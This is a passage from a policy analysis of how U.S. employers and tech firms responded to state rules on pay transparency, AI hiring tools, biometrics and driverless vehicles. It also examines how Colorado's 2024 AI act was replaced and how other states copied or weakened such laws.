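In June 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that large employers were advertising remote jobs open to people anywhere except Colorado. *Why some employers are avoiding remote workers in Colorado*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Johnson & Johnson had excluded the state for some senior manager jobs. Aaron Batilo, a software engineer near Denver, built a website where people could submit such advertisements. It listed 98 companies and 193 advertisements when The Colorado Sun checked it, and 110 companies when Becker's Hospital Review did. Some of these companies already had a large presence in Colorado. CBRE, a property firm with offices along the state's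 Front Range, advertised for a remote fund controller from any other state.

A list compiled by volunteers shows that some firms excluded Colorado, but not how common this was. Colorado's labor director pointed out that the state's own job board carried more than 30,000 remote jobs. The 193 advertisements on the volunteers' list would be about 0.6% of that number, though the two figures come from different sources and the volunteers surely missed some advertisements.

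The state then sampled hundreds of postings by Colorado and national employers. Under 1% of the remote postings excluded Coloradans, according to the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Notice Regarding Labor Law Compliance* (2021). The Division had an interest in a low number and didn't explain how it chose the sample, but its result is close to the rough calculation from the job board.

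Fear of penalties may have been one reason employers excluded Coloradans. Travis Good, who ran a cybersecurity company in Colorado, told The Colorado Sun that firms he had spoken to accepted the law's goals but worried about being penalized for mistakes. The law allows fines of $500 to $10,000 per violation. If Good was right, clearer guidance would have led some of these employers to consider Coloradans again without any change to the law.

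The Division's July 2021 notice to employers made excluding Coloradans pointless for most of them. Any employer with even one worker in Colorado had to disclose pay for every remote job, even if the advertisement turned Coloradans away. The Division exempted only jobs that had to be done entirely at sites in other states, such as a store in Phoenix. It reasoned that an employer who bars Coloradans from a remote job is stating a preference among applicants, not where the work can be done.

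An employer with no Colorado staff could still stay outside the law by never hiring anyone there. Once it made its first Colorado hire, it would have to disclose pay on all its remote jobs, which might deter a small company with a single promising applicant in Denver. Nobody seems to have measured how often this stopped a hire.

Colorado's new AI act makes it easier for employers to exclude Coloradans because its protection of job applicants depends largely on where they live. A Texas employer filling a remote job that is not tied to Colorado could turn Coloradans away before its software ranks anyone, and would then have no Colorado applicants to notify. Legislators could prevent this by copying the pay law and requiring any employer with Colorado staff to notify everyone who applies for a remote job. But the act would then protect Texans who apply to Texas companies, which would strengthen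 a constitutional challenge to it.

### What happened to advertisements and jobs

Arnold, Quach and Taska (2025), in *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market*, compared Colorado with other states before and after Colorado's pay transparency law took effect, using postings that the data company Lightcast collected from more than 45,000 websites. The share of Colorado postings that gave the pay rose from about 35% before the law to around 50% as soon as it took effect, and to almost 70% within a year.

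The researchers found no detectable fall in the number of Colorado postings. The average combination of employer, occupation and county had 0.4 postings a month in 2020, and they could rule out a drop of more than 0.025. That is about 6% of the starting level, so they could have missed a modest loss, though they call a drop of that size small. The test may also be weak for remote work, because the researchers dropped postings that lacked a county, and some remote postings probably lack one.

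The employment figures are more reassuring. Arnold and colleagues used unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of the country's workforce, and found a slight rise in employment in Colorado. Across all the state and local pay-disclosure laws that took effect before July 2024, even their most negative estimate ruled out a fall of more than 1%. This is good evidence that jobs did not leave in large numbers, but a small loss is still possible. The exclusions on Batilo's website would be far too few to show up in these figures.

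This finding is more impressive because the law seems to have raised pay. Wages rose by 1.3% in workers' reports on the website Glassdoor, and by about as much in the government records. Posted salaries rose by 3.6% for jobs whose advertisements had included pay all along. On the average posted Colorado salary of $53,300, a 1.3% increase is about $690 a year, far more than any AI notice would cost. Employers that had always disclosed pay raised wages too, so Arnold and colleagues think the law made employers compete harder for workers. If so, a company couldn't avoid paying more by leaving pay out of its advertisements, since it still had to match what other employers offered.

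The Upwork records from California support the same conclusion, since clients kept hiring Californians after AB5 made it riskier to use them as contractors. Neither case involved a rule expensive enough to threaten a whole line of business.

### Partial compliance was cheaper than leaving

Many employers obeyed Colorado's law for only some of their jobs. In 2021, about 65% of postings in the lowest-paid tenth of occupations included pay, compared with less than half in the highest-paid tenth. Arnold and colleagues think employers wanted to keep negotiating pay for the better-paid jobs.

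Small employers tended to disclose pay on all their jobs or none. Among employers with at least 100 postings, fewer than a fifth did either. This is hard to reconcile with the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' statement in its letter that the overwhelming majority of the state's largest employers had fixed their postings by early 2021. Part of the gap may arise because the law lets employers put pay on a linked page, which a collection of scraped advertisements could miss. The state later estimated compliance at over 80% by late 2023, which is higher than the researchers' figure for 2021 but means many advertisements still omitted pay.

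Employers faced little penalty for breaking the law. In the first months, the Division waived every fine because employers agreed to fix their postings. By October 2024, it had received 1,747 complaints and collected $238,000, or about $136 per complaint. A company that wanted to hide an executive's salary could leave it out of the posting and add it if somebody complained, which would have cost much less than moving the job to another state.

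These low fines also limit what the case can show. Employers stayed under a rule that the state enforced gently, and some might have behaved differently if the state had fined them $10,000 for every missing salary.

### Most employers disclosed pay only where they had to

After Colorado's law took effect, national employers commonly complied separately, adding pay to their job postings in Colorado but not in other states. Large employers' Colorado postings became far more likely to include pay than large employers' postings elsewhere. In the other states, the share of postings with pay stayed between 30% and 40% throughout 2021, with little trend. That share would have risen if many national employers had added pay to all their postings.

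This fits the cost comparison between one version and two, because a salary range belongs to a particular job and leaving it out in Phoenix costs the employer nothing. For remote jobs, the wording of Colorado's law, rather than employers' choice, spread pay disclosure to applicants in other states. An employer with Colorado staff had to show the pay to everyone who saw the advertisement, so a Texan looking for remote work also benefited.

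The advertising data could miss some spread of pay disclosure among national companies, because the average for the other states includes local companies with no connection to Colorado. The postings also end in December 2021, before similar laws took effect in New York City, California and Washington. By March 2025, ten more states and five local governments had followed Colorado. Each new law gives national employers another reason to put pay in every advertisement rather than keep track of where it is required, but this data can't show how many have done so.

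### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly audits that compare how a hiring tool treats people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8, which auditors call the impact ratio. Federal agencies generally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. Employers must publish a summary of the audit, but the city doesn't require any particular result.

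For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audit summaries and candidate notices, as a job seeker might. They searched in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
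| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or fast food. Some employers may also have sent the notice only after a person applied.

The second row is weak evidence that the city's rule had spread to employers elsewhere. Four audits are very few, and an employer with no vacancy in New York that autumn may have had one in the summer.

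A newer count found more audits, but still few. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report they cite, but much of that software may fall outside the law. Past audits are also hard to count because employers sometimes replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

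### The way out of the audit law

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. The rules can therefore cover a piece of software at one company but not at another.

Read literally, the law can cover an employer that relies less on software than one it exempts. Suppose one employer bases its decisions 40% on a software score, 30% on a recruiter's view and 30% on a work sample. The law applies because the score counts for more than either of the other factors. If a second employer bases its decisions half on the score and half on the recruiter's view, the law doesn't apply, because the score doesn't outweigh the recruiter's view.

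Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the test and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided. Consumer Reports emailed the employers in the *Null Compliance* sample. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

A missing audit therefore doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. This uncertainty, called "null compliance" in the study, means that researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

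Some employers had a good legal reason to keep an audit private. A poor result could help rejected applicants sue under federal discrimination law, where damages could far exceed the city's fines. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market would fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with two results below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

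An employer that can avoid New York City's law by changing how much its recruiters rely on a score has no reason to move a job to Newark. So the lack of reported departures from the city is poor evidence of how employers would respond to a rule they couldn't avoid. Colorado's AI act should be a better test from January 2027, because it covers rankings that are more than a trivial factor in a decision.

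### Employers that gave up the tool

One of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. It kept the jobs there but withdrew the software, which makes it the study's clearest case of a company treating the city differently.

Other employers may have done the same. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that some clients had stopped using AI in hiring because of the law (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*). Some worried that they would now reach a less diverse group of candidates. He didn't say how many had stopped, or whether they had dropped the tools only in New York or across the country.

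Whether applicants gain from this depends on what replaces the software. Schulman's clients feared a return to alumni networks and word of mouth. In her book on hiring algorithms, journalism professor Hilke Schellmann describes a tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", but she doesn't think hiring by people alone is the answer either. A local audit requirement could lead firms to improve a bad tool, drop it or replace it with something worse, and the number of published audits doesn't show which of these happened.

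### How hard the city looked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints but received few, because applicants rarely know that software was involved. The department's commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

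DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. State auditors called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents.

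These findings make the law a weaker test of how companies respond to a strict rule. They also show that an employer can publish an audit without complying, so some of the 18 employers the students counted may have posted audits that didn't meet the law's requirements.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget and staff and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so it isn't clear how much of the effort will go to hiring. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees, which could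 supply some of the missing facts. If enforcement gets tougher, researchers could repeat the 2023 search to see whether employers publish more audits, drop more tools or start assigning remote jobs to offices outside the city.

### Features withheld from Illinois

Makers of consumer products have excluded strict states more openly than employers have. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

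In 2018, Google's Arts & Culture app began matching users' selfies to faces in paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas, which both have biometric laws. Sony does not sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognizes faces, in Illinois. Meta switched off some face filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022. Each company withheld one feature or product but kept its other business in the state.

Meta withdrew that feature from only two states, but it withdrew another worldwide. Facebook had suggested names for the faces in users' photos, and the company agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over this. In November 2021, it announced that it would shut down the face recognition system everywhere. It cited general concerns about the technology and uncertainty about regulation, so Illinois was at most one reason among several.

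The law also covers employers, many of whom have used fingerprint scanners to record when people start and finish work. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the hamburger chain told the Illinois Supreme Court that its workers' claim might cost it more than $17 billion. A restaurant facing that risk can't serve its Chicago customers from Indiana, but it can ask workers for written consent or replace the scanner, and either costs much less than closing.

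In August 2025, Illinois also barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. The Associated Press reported that fall that companies had responded in different ways. The maker of Ash, a mental-health app, blocked users in Illinois and invited them to email their legislators. Another company, Earkick, stopped calling its chatbot a counselor and began calling it a self-care tool. Others changed nothing while they waited to see what the law meant. Nobody has counted how many companies chose each course, and a new label doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot behaves differently.

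### Driverless vehicles

A company can choose where to test driverless cars, so testing can move between states more easily than a taxi service can. In December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the $150 permit that California required. It argued that the cars didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel. California canceled the cars' registrations a week later, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them.

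Uber's move to Arizona is the clearest case here of a company moving an activity to a more permissive state. But California's permit was cheap, and about twenty other companies already had one. Uber also got one within months and resumed testing in California while continuing in Arizona. In March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. The Arizona governor, who had welcomed Uber, suspended its testing, and the company soon closed its program in the state.

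Self-driving truck companies have sorted themselves between states more slowly. Texas has allowed vehicles without a driver since 2017, while California's rules kept self-driving heavy trucks off its public roads for years. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Besides permissive rules, Texas offered busy freight routes and mild winters. Trucks in Texas don't replace trucks in California, because freight has to travel on particular roads, so California lost an early start in the industry more than it lost existing jobs.

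In November 2026, a California order seemed to affect other states too. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, and that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Waymo might have paused the rides for safety even without the order, because its cars share much of their software and a fault that appeared in California could also appear in Arizona. How the rides resume may help show whether the order or safety concerns led to the national pause. If Waymo returns to freeways in other states while California's order still stands, the order itself will have had little effect beyond California.

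### What employers say in surveys

There is little good survey evidence on how multistate employers handle different AI rules. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) told New York City's council on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that most of the state's small businesses worry about a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws. The Chamber opposed much of the legislation before the council, and businesses' worries about these laws don't show how they respond to them. Many small businesses also hire in only one state, so they don't have to choose between one national process and several local ones.

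Consumer Reports received only 26 replies, but they are more useful because they describe what firms do. A better survey would ask large employers whether they give applicants in Texas the notice that Illinois requires, whether they use a given tool in every state, and when each practice began.

### Sorting the cases

| Response | Case | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the work | No clear loss of postings or jobs after Colorado's pay law | Measured by Arnold and colleagues |
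| Moving the work | Uber's testing in Arizona | One documented case |
| Geographic exclusion | Remote jobs closed to Coloradans | Measured by the state at under 1%; volunteers' list |
| Geographic exclusion | Face-recognition features and the Ash app in Illinois | Anecdotes |
| Split compliance | Pay in Colorado advertisements but not in others | Measured, for 2021 only |
| Uniform compliance | Facebook's face recognition; Waymo's freeway pause | Anecdotes with other possible causes |
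| Changing or dropping the tool | Hiring software withdrawn from New York City jobs | One survey reply; a lawyer's account |
| Changing or dropping the tool | Earkick's new description of its chatbot | Anecdote |
| Noncompliance | Colorado advertisements without pay | Measured, though linked pay pages may inflate it |
| Impossible to classify | New York employers with no published audit | Measured absence, unknown reason |

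None of these companies tried to escape a rule by reincorporating. The table omits Aurora's trucks because the company started in Texas and didn't move an existing service there.

The size of the penalty helps explain which firms excluded a state. A selfie feature with a million users in Illinois could expose its maker to $1 billion in claims at $1,000 each, and the feature probably earned very little there. Colorado collected an average of $136 for each complaint about a job advertisement, and employers that excluded Coloradans gave up applicants. Most state AI rules for employers are more like Colorado's pay law, with small fines and no new right for workers to sue. More employers would probably exclude a state that let rejected applicants claim thousands of dollars each.

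Even then, employers might keep hiring in the state but stop using the software there, since that costs them less than withholding the jobs. The employer that stopped using its tools for New York City positions did this. A study that looked only for missing jobs would count that employer as unaffected, even though its New York applicants went through a different hiring process from its other applicants.

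## Whether legislatures copy strict rules or weaken them

Few employers seem to have moved work to escape a state's rule, but legislators might weaken a rule simply because they fear losing business. They might also copy another state's rule because it seems to work. The best-documented case is Colorado, which replaced its broad 2024 AI act before it took effect.

### Four ways a policy spreads

Policy diffusion is political scientists' term for the spread of a policy from one government to another. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest U.S. cities from 1975 to 2000 and found evidence of four mechanisms. The last column below applies each mechanism to state AI rules.

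| Mechanism | What happens | What Shipan and Volden expected | What would show it in AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Officials adopt a policy that has succeeded elsewhere | A city is likelier to act when many others in its state have acted | Legislators cite another state's results, such as how often human reviewers reverse a decision |
| Economic competition | Officials weigh the business they would lose or gain, given what neighbors do | A city is less likely to act when nearby cities could profit from it | Legislators soften a bill because they think firms will go to laxer states |
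| Imitation | Officials copy a government they want to resemble | A city follows its nearest larger neighbor | A small state enacts California's text without asking how it has worked |
| Coercion | A higher level of government pressures or overrides a lower one | A city is less likely to act once a state law covers it, especially if the law bars stricter local rules | A state retreats after a federal lawsuit or a threat to its funding |

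Learning and imitation can look the same from outside, because both end with one government adopting another's law. Shipan and Volden compare learning to keeping your hand off a hot burner after seeing someone else touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did. To tell them apart in a legislature, researchers need to know whether anyone asked about the law's consequences.

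Economic competition can also raise standards. If employers save money when neighboring states require the same notice, a state may gain business by matching its neighbors.

Shipan and Volden couldn't measure directly whether each city's antismoking law had succeeded, so they used the number of cities that had adopted one as a sign that others had a chance to learn. They thought this was reasonable because cities rarely repealed these laws and other research had found that they worked. Neither condition holds for Colorado's first AI act, which the state repealed before anyone could see its effects. Other states could learn how hard it was to pass and keep such a law, but not whether it reduced discrimination.

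In the antismoking study, larger cities were less afraid of losing business and better at learning from other cities. If states behave similarly, Colorado, with about 6 million people, should yield to threats of lost business more readily than California, with about 39 million.

### How Colorado replaced its act

State senators Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and James Maroney of Connecticut worked together on identical AI bills that other states could copy. As Colorado's final votes approached, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced he would veto his state's version. Rodriguez went ahead anyway, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Colorado's bill, SB 24-205, passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7.

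Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, but wrote to legislators that he had reservations. He, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser also signed a letter promising to revise the law, which was due to take effect in February 2026.

In August 2025, Rodriguez tried to replace the 2024 act during a special session. His bill reduced the disclosures required of companies. Late on a Sunday he added joint and several liability, which would let an injured person recover full damages from either the developer of a system or the company using it. Technology companies objected, and by Monday night he had given up on replacing the act. The legislature instead delayed it until June 30, 2026.

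Polis convened a working group that fall, and it released a draft on March 17, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On April 9, xAI sued to block the 2024 act. The U.S. Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, and three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement with the state's agreement. Rodriguez's replacement bill, SB 26-189, came out on May 1. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported, and Polis signed it on May 14.

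Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, compares the two acts in detail. The main changes are:

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management | A program for managing risks, plus yearly impact assessments | Neither |
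| Which systems count | Those that are a substantial factor in a decision | Those that are more than a trivial factor and actually affect the outcome |
| Notice | Longer disclosures | A short notice before use and an explanation after an adverse decision |
| Human review and correction of data | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing violations | A legal defense for companies that met certain conditions | Usually 60 days to fix the problem |

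An impact assessment would have required employers to check for discrimination before anyone complained. Under the replacement, employers do not have to test the software.

The replacement is stricter in a few ways. It can protect people from other states who seek a job in Colorado. It also bans contract terms that shift liability for discrimination from one company to another, so a vendor can't use its greater bargaining power to make customers pay for the vendor's own discrimination.

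### The order that still protects employers

The April order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*, the attorney general may not investigate or punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law while the case continues. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. In mid-November 2026, the docket showed no request.

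Employers will therefore have duties under the new act from January 1, 2027, but the only official who can enforce it may have to wait months to do so. Read literally, the order bars him from ever pursuing violations from that period, and its wording does not limit this protection to xAI. The parties could still ask the court to change the order. The privacy group EPIC points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new act removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, so some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot.

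No court has decided whether the 2024 act was constitutional. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument could be used against any state law that requires testing for disparate impact, but it has little bearing on a law that only requires notice.

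### What weakened the Colorado act

xAI's lawsuit came too late to explain the replacement bill's content. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that the bill was virtually identical to the working group's March draft, which predated the suit. The only notable change made the bill stricter. The draft gave companies the right to fix violations within 90 days, and legislators cut this to 60 days and made the right expire in 2030. The suit may still have helped the bill pass, since legislators who preferred the 2024 act could no longer count on the state enforcing it in June.

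Federal pressure began earlier, in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's act (Holland & Knight 2026). Rodriguez said his new bill responded to an administration that had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI." But the legislature had already delayed the act in August, and the working group was under way by the time Trump signed the order.

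Governor Polis wanted a narrower law before any threat from xAI or Washington. His administration had urged Rodriguez to set up a task force instead of passing the 2024 bill. In his signing letter, Polis warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition, and he later supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. Weiser's office, by contrast, testified in 2024 that the bill contained too few safeguards.

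Rodriguez blamed lobbying, telling a Senate committee that technology companies had spent enough on the issue to build a new wing of the Capitol. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended the working group, whose meetings were not fully public. But the group also included labor representatives, and a coalition of unions and consumer groups called the resulting bill "a good first step". Their support doesn't show that they preferred it to the 2024 act, because by then the realistic alternatives may have been another delay or a law that nobody enforced.

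Companies also warned that they would leave. During the August fight, technology leaders predicted that the liability clause would drive AI development to other states, none of which had such a clause. A policy director at the Boulder Chamber said he had talked with businesses that were pausing expansions, considering moves or rethinking plans to come to Colorado. These accounts come from *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, which names none of the businesses and appeared in The Sum & Substance, a site published by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Still, Rodriguez dropped the clause within about a day because of opposition that included these warnings.

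Groups representing school boards and school executives also wanted the delay, saying schools couldn't afford to comply by February. School districts can't move to another state, so some of the resistance was about the cost of complying and would have existed even if no firm could move.

The best explanation for the narrower law is that Governor Polis and much of the business community wanted one from the beginning, and federal opposition then made it harder for the sponsor, Rodriguez, to refuse. Fear of losing business to other states also contributed, most clearly in August 2025, but it doesn't look like the only cause, or one that can be separated from ordinary opposition to an expensive rule. Rodriguez gave up protections he still wanted, which fits a race to the bottom, but Polis had never been comfortable with them.

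### Palantir's move to Florida

Critics linked the act to Palantir's departure more often than to any other company's. Palantir, a data-analysis company, was then Colorado's most valuable listed firm. On February 17, 2026, it announced in a one-sentence post that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Polis had not known about it beforehand.

Complete Colorado's *Palantir's sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026), an opinion piece by a fellow at a free-market think tank, says Palantir "made no bones about what prompted the move" out of the state. Its evidence is a passage in Palantir's annual report that compares Colorado's act with the EU's AI Act. The passage comes from the report's list of risks, where public companies describe almost anything that might hurt them, and it doesn't mention moving. Palantir had also listed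 the act as a risk a year earlier. Even The Gazette's *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026), an editorial that calls Colorado hostile to business, says the company had given no official reasons.

Moving its headquarters would also have been a poor way to avoid the act, which applied to any developer doing business in Colorado. Palantir may have left for other reasons. Protesters had gathered outside its Denver office over its work for U.S. immigration authorities, and Colorado legislators were proposing to reduce corporate tax deductions. The company had moved before, from California in 2020.

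It is also unclear how many jobs left. Polis said Palantir executives had told him the company employed about 500 people in the state, while a software firm estimated 87. Bloomberg's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) reported that the new headquarters was, at least at first, in a co-working space. According to The Denver Gazette's *Palantir exit could deal $178M blow to Colorado economy* (2026), the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, estimated that relocating 90 workers would cut the state's economic output by $178 million. That is almost $2 million per worker, about twice Palantir's worldwide revenue per employee. The estimate may include resulting losses at other businesses, but it applies only if the workers leave.

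Palantir's move can't have started the retreat, because legislators had already delayed the act once and Polis had already convened the working group. The move could still have worried legislators, since it came a month before the group's draft.

### How California and Connecticut tried again

In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, the first bill on dismissal by software, in October 2025 instead of signing it and seeking changes. State Senator Jerry McNerney reintroduced it as SB 947 on February 2, 2026, with revisions that addressed the governor's objections, according to Epstein Becker Green. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Newsom signed it a month later.

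During those months legislators removed workers' right to sue and the coverage of independent contractors from the bill. McNerney ended up with less than he had proposed, much as Rodriguez did. But California had no ban on dismissal by software alone before SB 947, so employees there gained a protection that workers in other states lack. A researcher would therefore record a weaker rule when comparing SB 947 with SB 7, but a stronger one when comparing the state's 2027 law with its 2025 law.

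Connecticut's 2024 bill failed, and Maroney's 2025 bill passed the state Senate but died in the House. Lamont, who had threatened to veto the 2024 bill, signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026, less than two weeks after Polis signed Colorado's replacement law. Epstein Becker Green's summary of SB 5's employment provisions lists notices to workers and applicants but no duty of care or yearly impact assessment. Connecticut and Colorado had started with identical bills, and both ended up requiring notice.

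SB 5 scales back the 2024 bill but also adds to it. It makes employers say whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. It also stops them from using AI as a defense to a discrimination claim, though a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias.

### Where Colorado's language came from and where it went

Some of the 2024 act's language may have come from a company the act would have regulated. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company." The company, Workday, said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado. Rodriguez said Connecticut's bill had influenced his. Workday welcomed the Colorado act as a first step and hoped other states would align with it.

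A vendor that sells nationwide has good reason to want one moderate rule everywhere, even in states where it would otherwise face no rule. This fits Bradford's account of why firms lobby for strict rules. Workday's support also suggests that not all technology companies wanted the act gone.

The shared framework divides duties between "developers" and "deployers" of "high-risk" systems that influence "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It requires reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. In Texas, Republican legislator Giovanni Capriglione filed a bill based on a similar framework, House Bill 1709, in December 2024. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, House Bill 2094, in early 2025.

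Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the Virginia bill on March 24, 2025, warning in his veto message that it would harm job creation and discourage new business investment. This is the plainest official appeal to economic competition in these episodes. But his warning doesn't show that investment would have gone elsewhere, and a governor who dislikes regulation for other reasons may still cite jobs as the most persuasive argument.

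In March 2025 Capriglione replaced the Texas proposal with House Bill 149, which dropped the duty of care and impact assessments for private employers and instead prohibited using AI with intent to discriminate. Governor Abbott signed it that June. The final act still made Texas one of the few states with a general AI law, so it counts as copying the subject of Colorado's act while rejecting its main duties.

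Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that Colorado's replacement law still distinguishes developers from deployers. The original framework's terms have therefore lasted better than its obligations. The duty of care will not be in force in Colorado, Virginia or Texas, and Connecticut's new employment rules don't include it either.

Legislators had little evidence to learn from when they made these choices. By 2025, 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 had published reports. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that these reports emphasized benefits over risks and often treated the risks briefly and vaguely. The paper also cites earlier research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Studying AI might lead states to regulate it, but a legislature that already wants to regulate is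 also more likely to set up a committee.

### Warehouse quotas

Legislatures weakened warehouse quota laws much less when they copied them. Some warehouses use software to track how fast each person works and to discipline those who fall behind. California's Assembly Bill 701, signed in September 2021, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing. The law bars quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the bathroom, and it lets workers request records of their own speed.

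New York passed a similar law in 2022, followed by Minnesota and Washington in 2023 and Oregon in 2024. All four kept the core of the California law, which is written disclosure and a ban on quotas that interfere with breaks.

Some of the copies are stricter than California's law in places. New York lets workers request combined speed data for colleagues doing similar work, so they can see whether their own quota is unusual. California's Labor Commissioner must consider an investigation if a warehouse's injury rate reaches 1.5 times the industry average, while Minnesota requires one at 1.3 times. But Minnesota's law applies only to employers with at least 250 employees in a single warehouse or 1,000 warehouse workers across the state. California's single-warehouse threshold is 100, so Minnesota's law leaves out some mid-sized sites that California's would cover.

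Companies that promise next-day delivery need warehouses near their customers, so their threats to leave a state are less believable. The quota laws also burden a small group of large employers, while Colorado's 2024 act also covered schools, hospitals, banks and software startups. Both differences probably helped the quota laws survive.

Politics is another likely reason the laws spread. Democrats controlled the legislature in all five states, and unions campaigned for the laws. New York's legislature passed its version in June 2022, five months after California's took effect. That left hardly any time to learn from results, so imitation or a coordinated campaign explains the vote better. The spread had limits even among Democrats, since Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois vetoed a warehouse bill in March 2025.

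### Convergence on notice

For hiring and management software in general, states are converging mainly on requiring employers to tell people about it. In May 2026, two weeks after Connecticut's legislature passed SB 5, the Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed rules for the notices that employers there must give. The proposed contents of those notices overlapped heavily with what Connecticut's bill requires.

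| Contents of the notice | Connecticut SB 5 | Illinois draft rules | Colorado SB 26-189, before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the employer uses the software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the product | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name of the developer | No | Yes | No |
| Purpose and type of decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Categories of personal data | Yes, and how the tool assesses them | Yes | No |
| Types of job affected | No | Yes | No |

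An employer that had written a Connecticut notice would already have had most of what the Illinois draft required. This overlap doesn't prove that Illinois copied Connecticut, because both could have drawn on earlier bills or on privacy law. Colorado requires less at the start, but an employer must describe the tool's role if the decision goes against the applicant.

Illinois withdrew the draft on June 2 and canceled the hearing on it. The statute still requires employers to give notice, so the state weakened only its guidance. The withdrawal alone doesn't show whether employers' objections, federal pressure or drafting problems caused it. Epstein Becker Green still recommends the withdrawn text as the best guide to compliance, so it may influence employers' notices even though it never became a rule.

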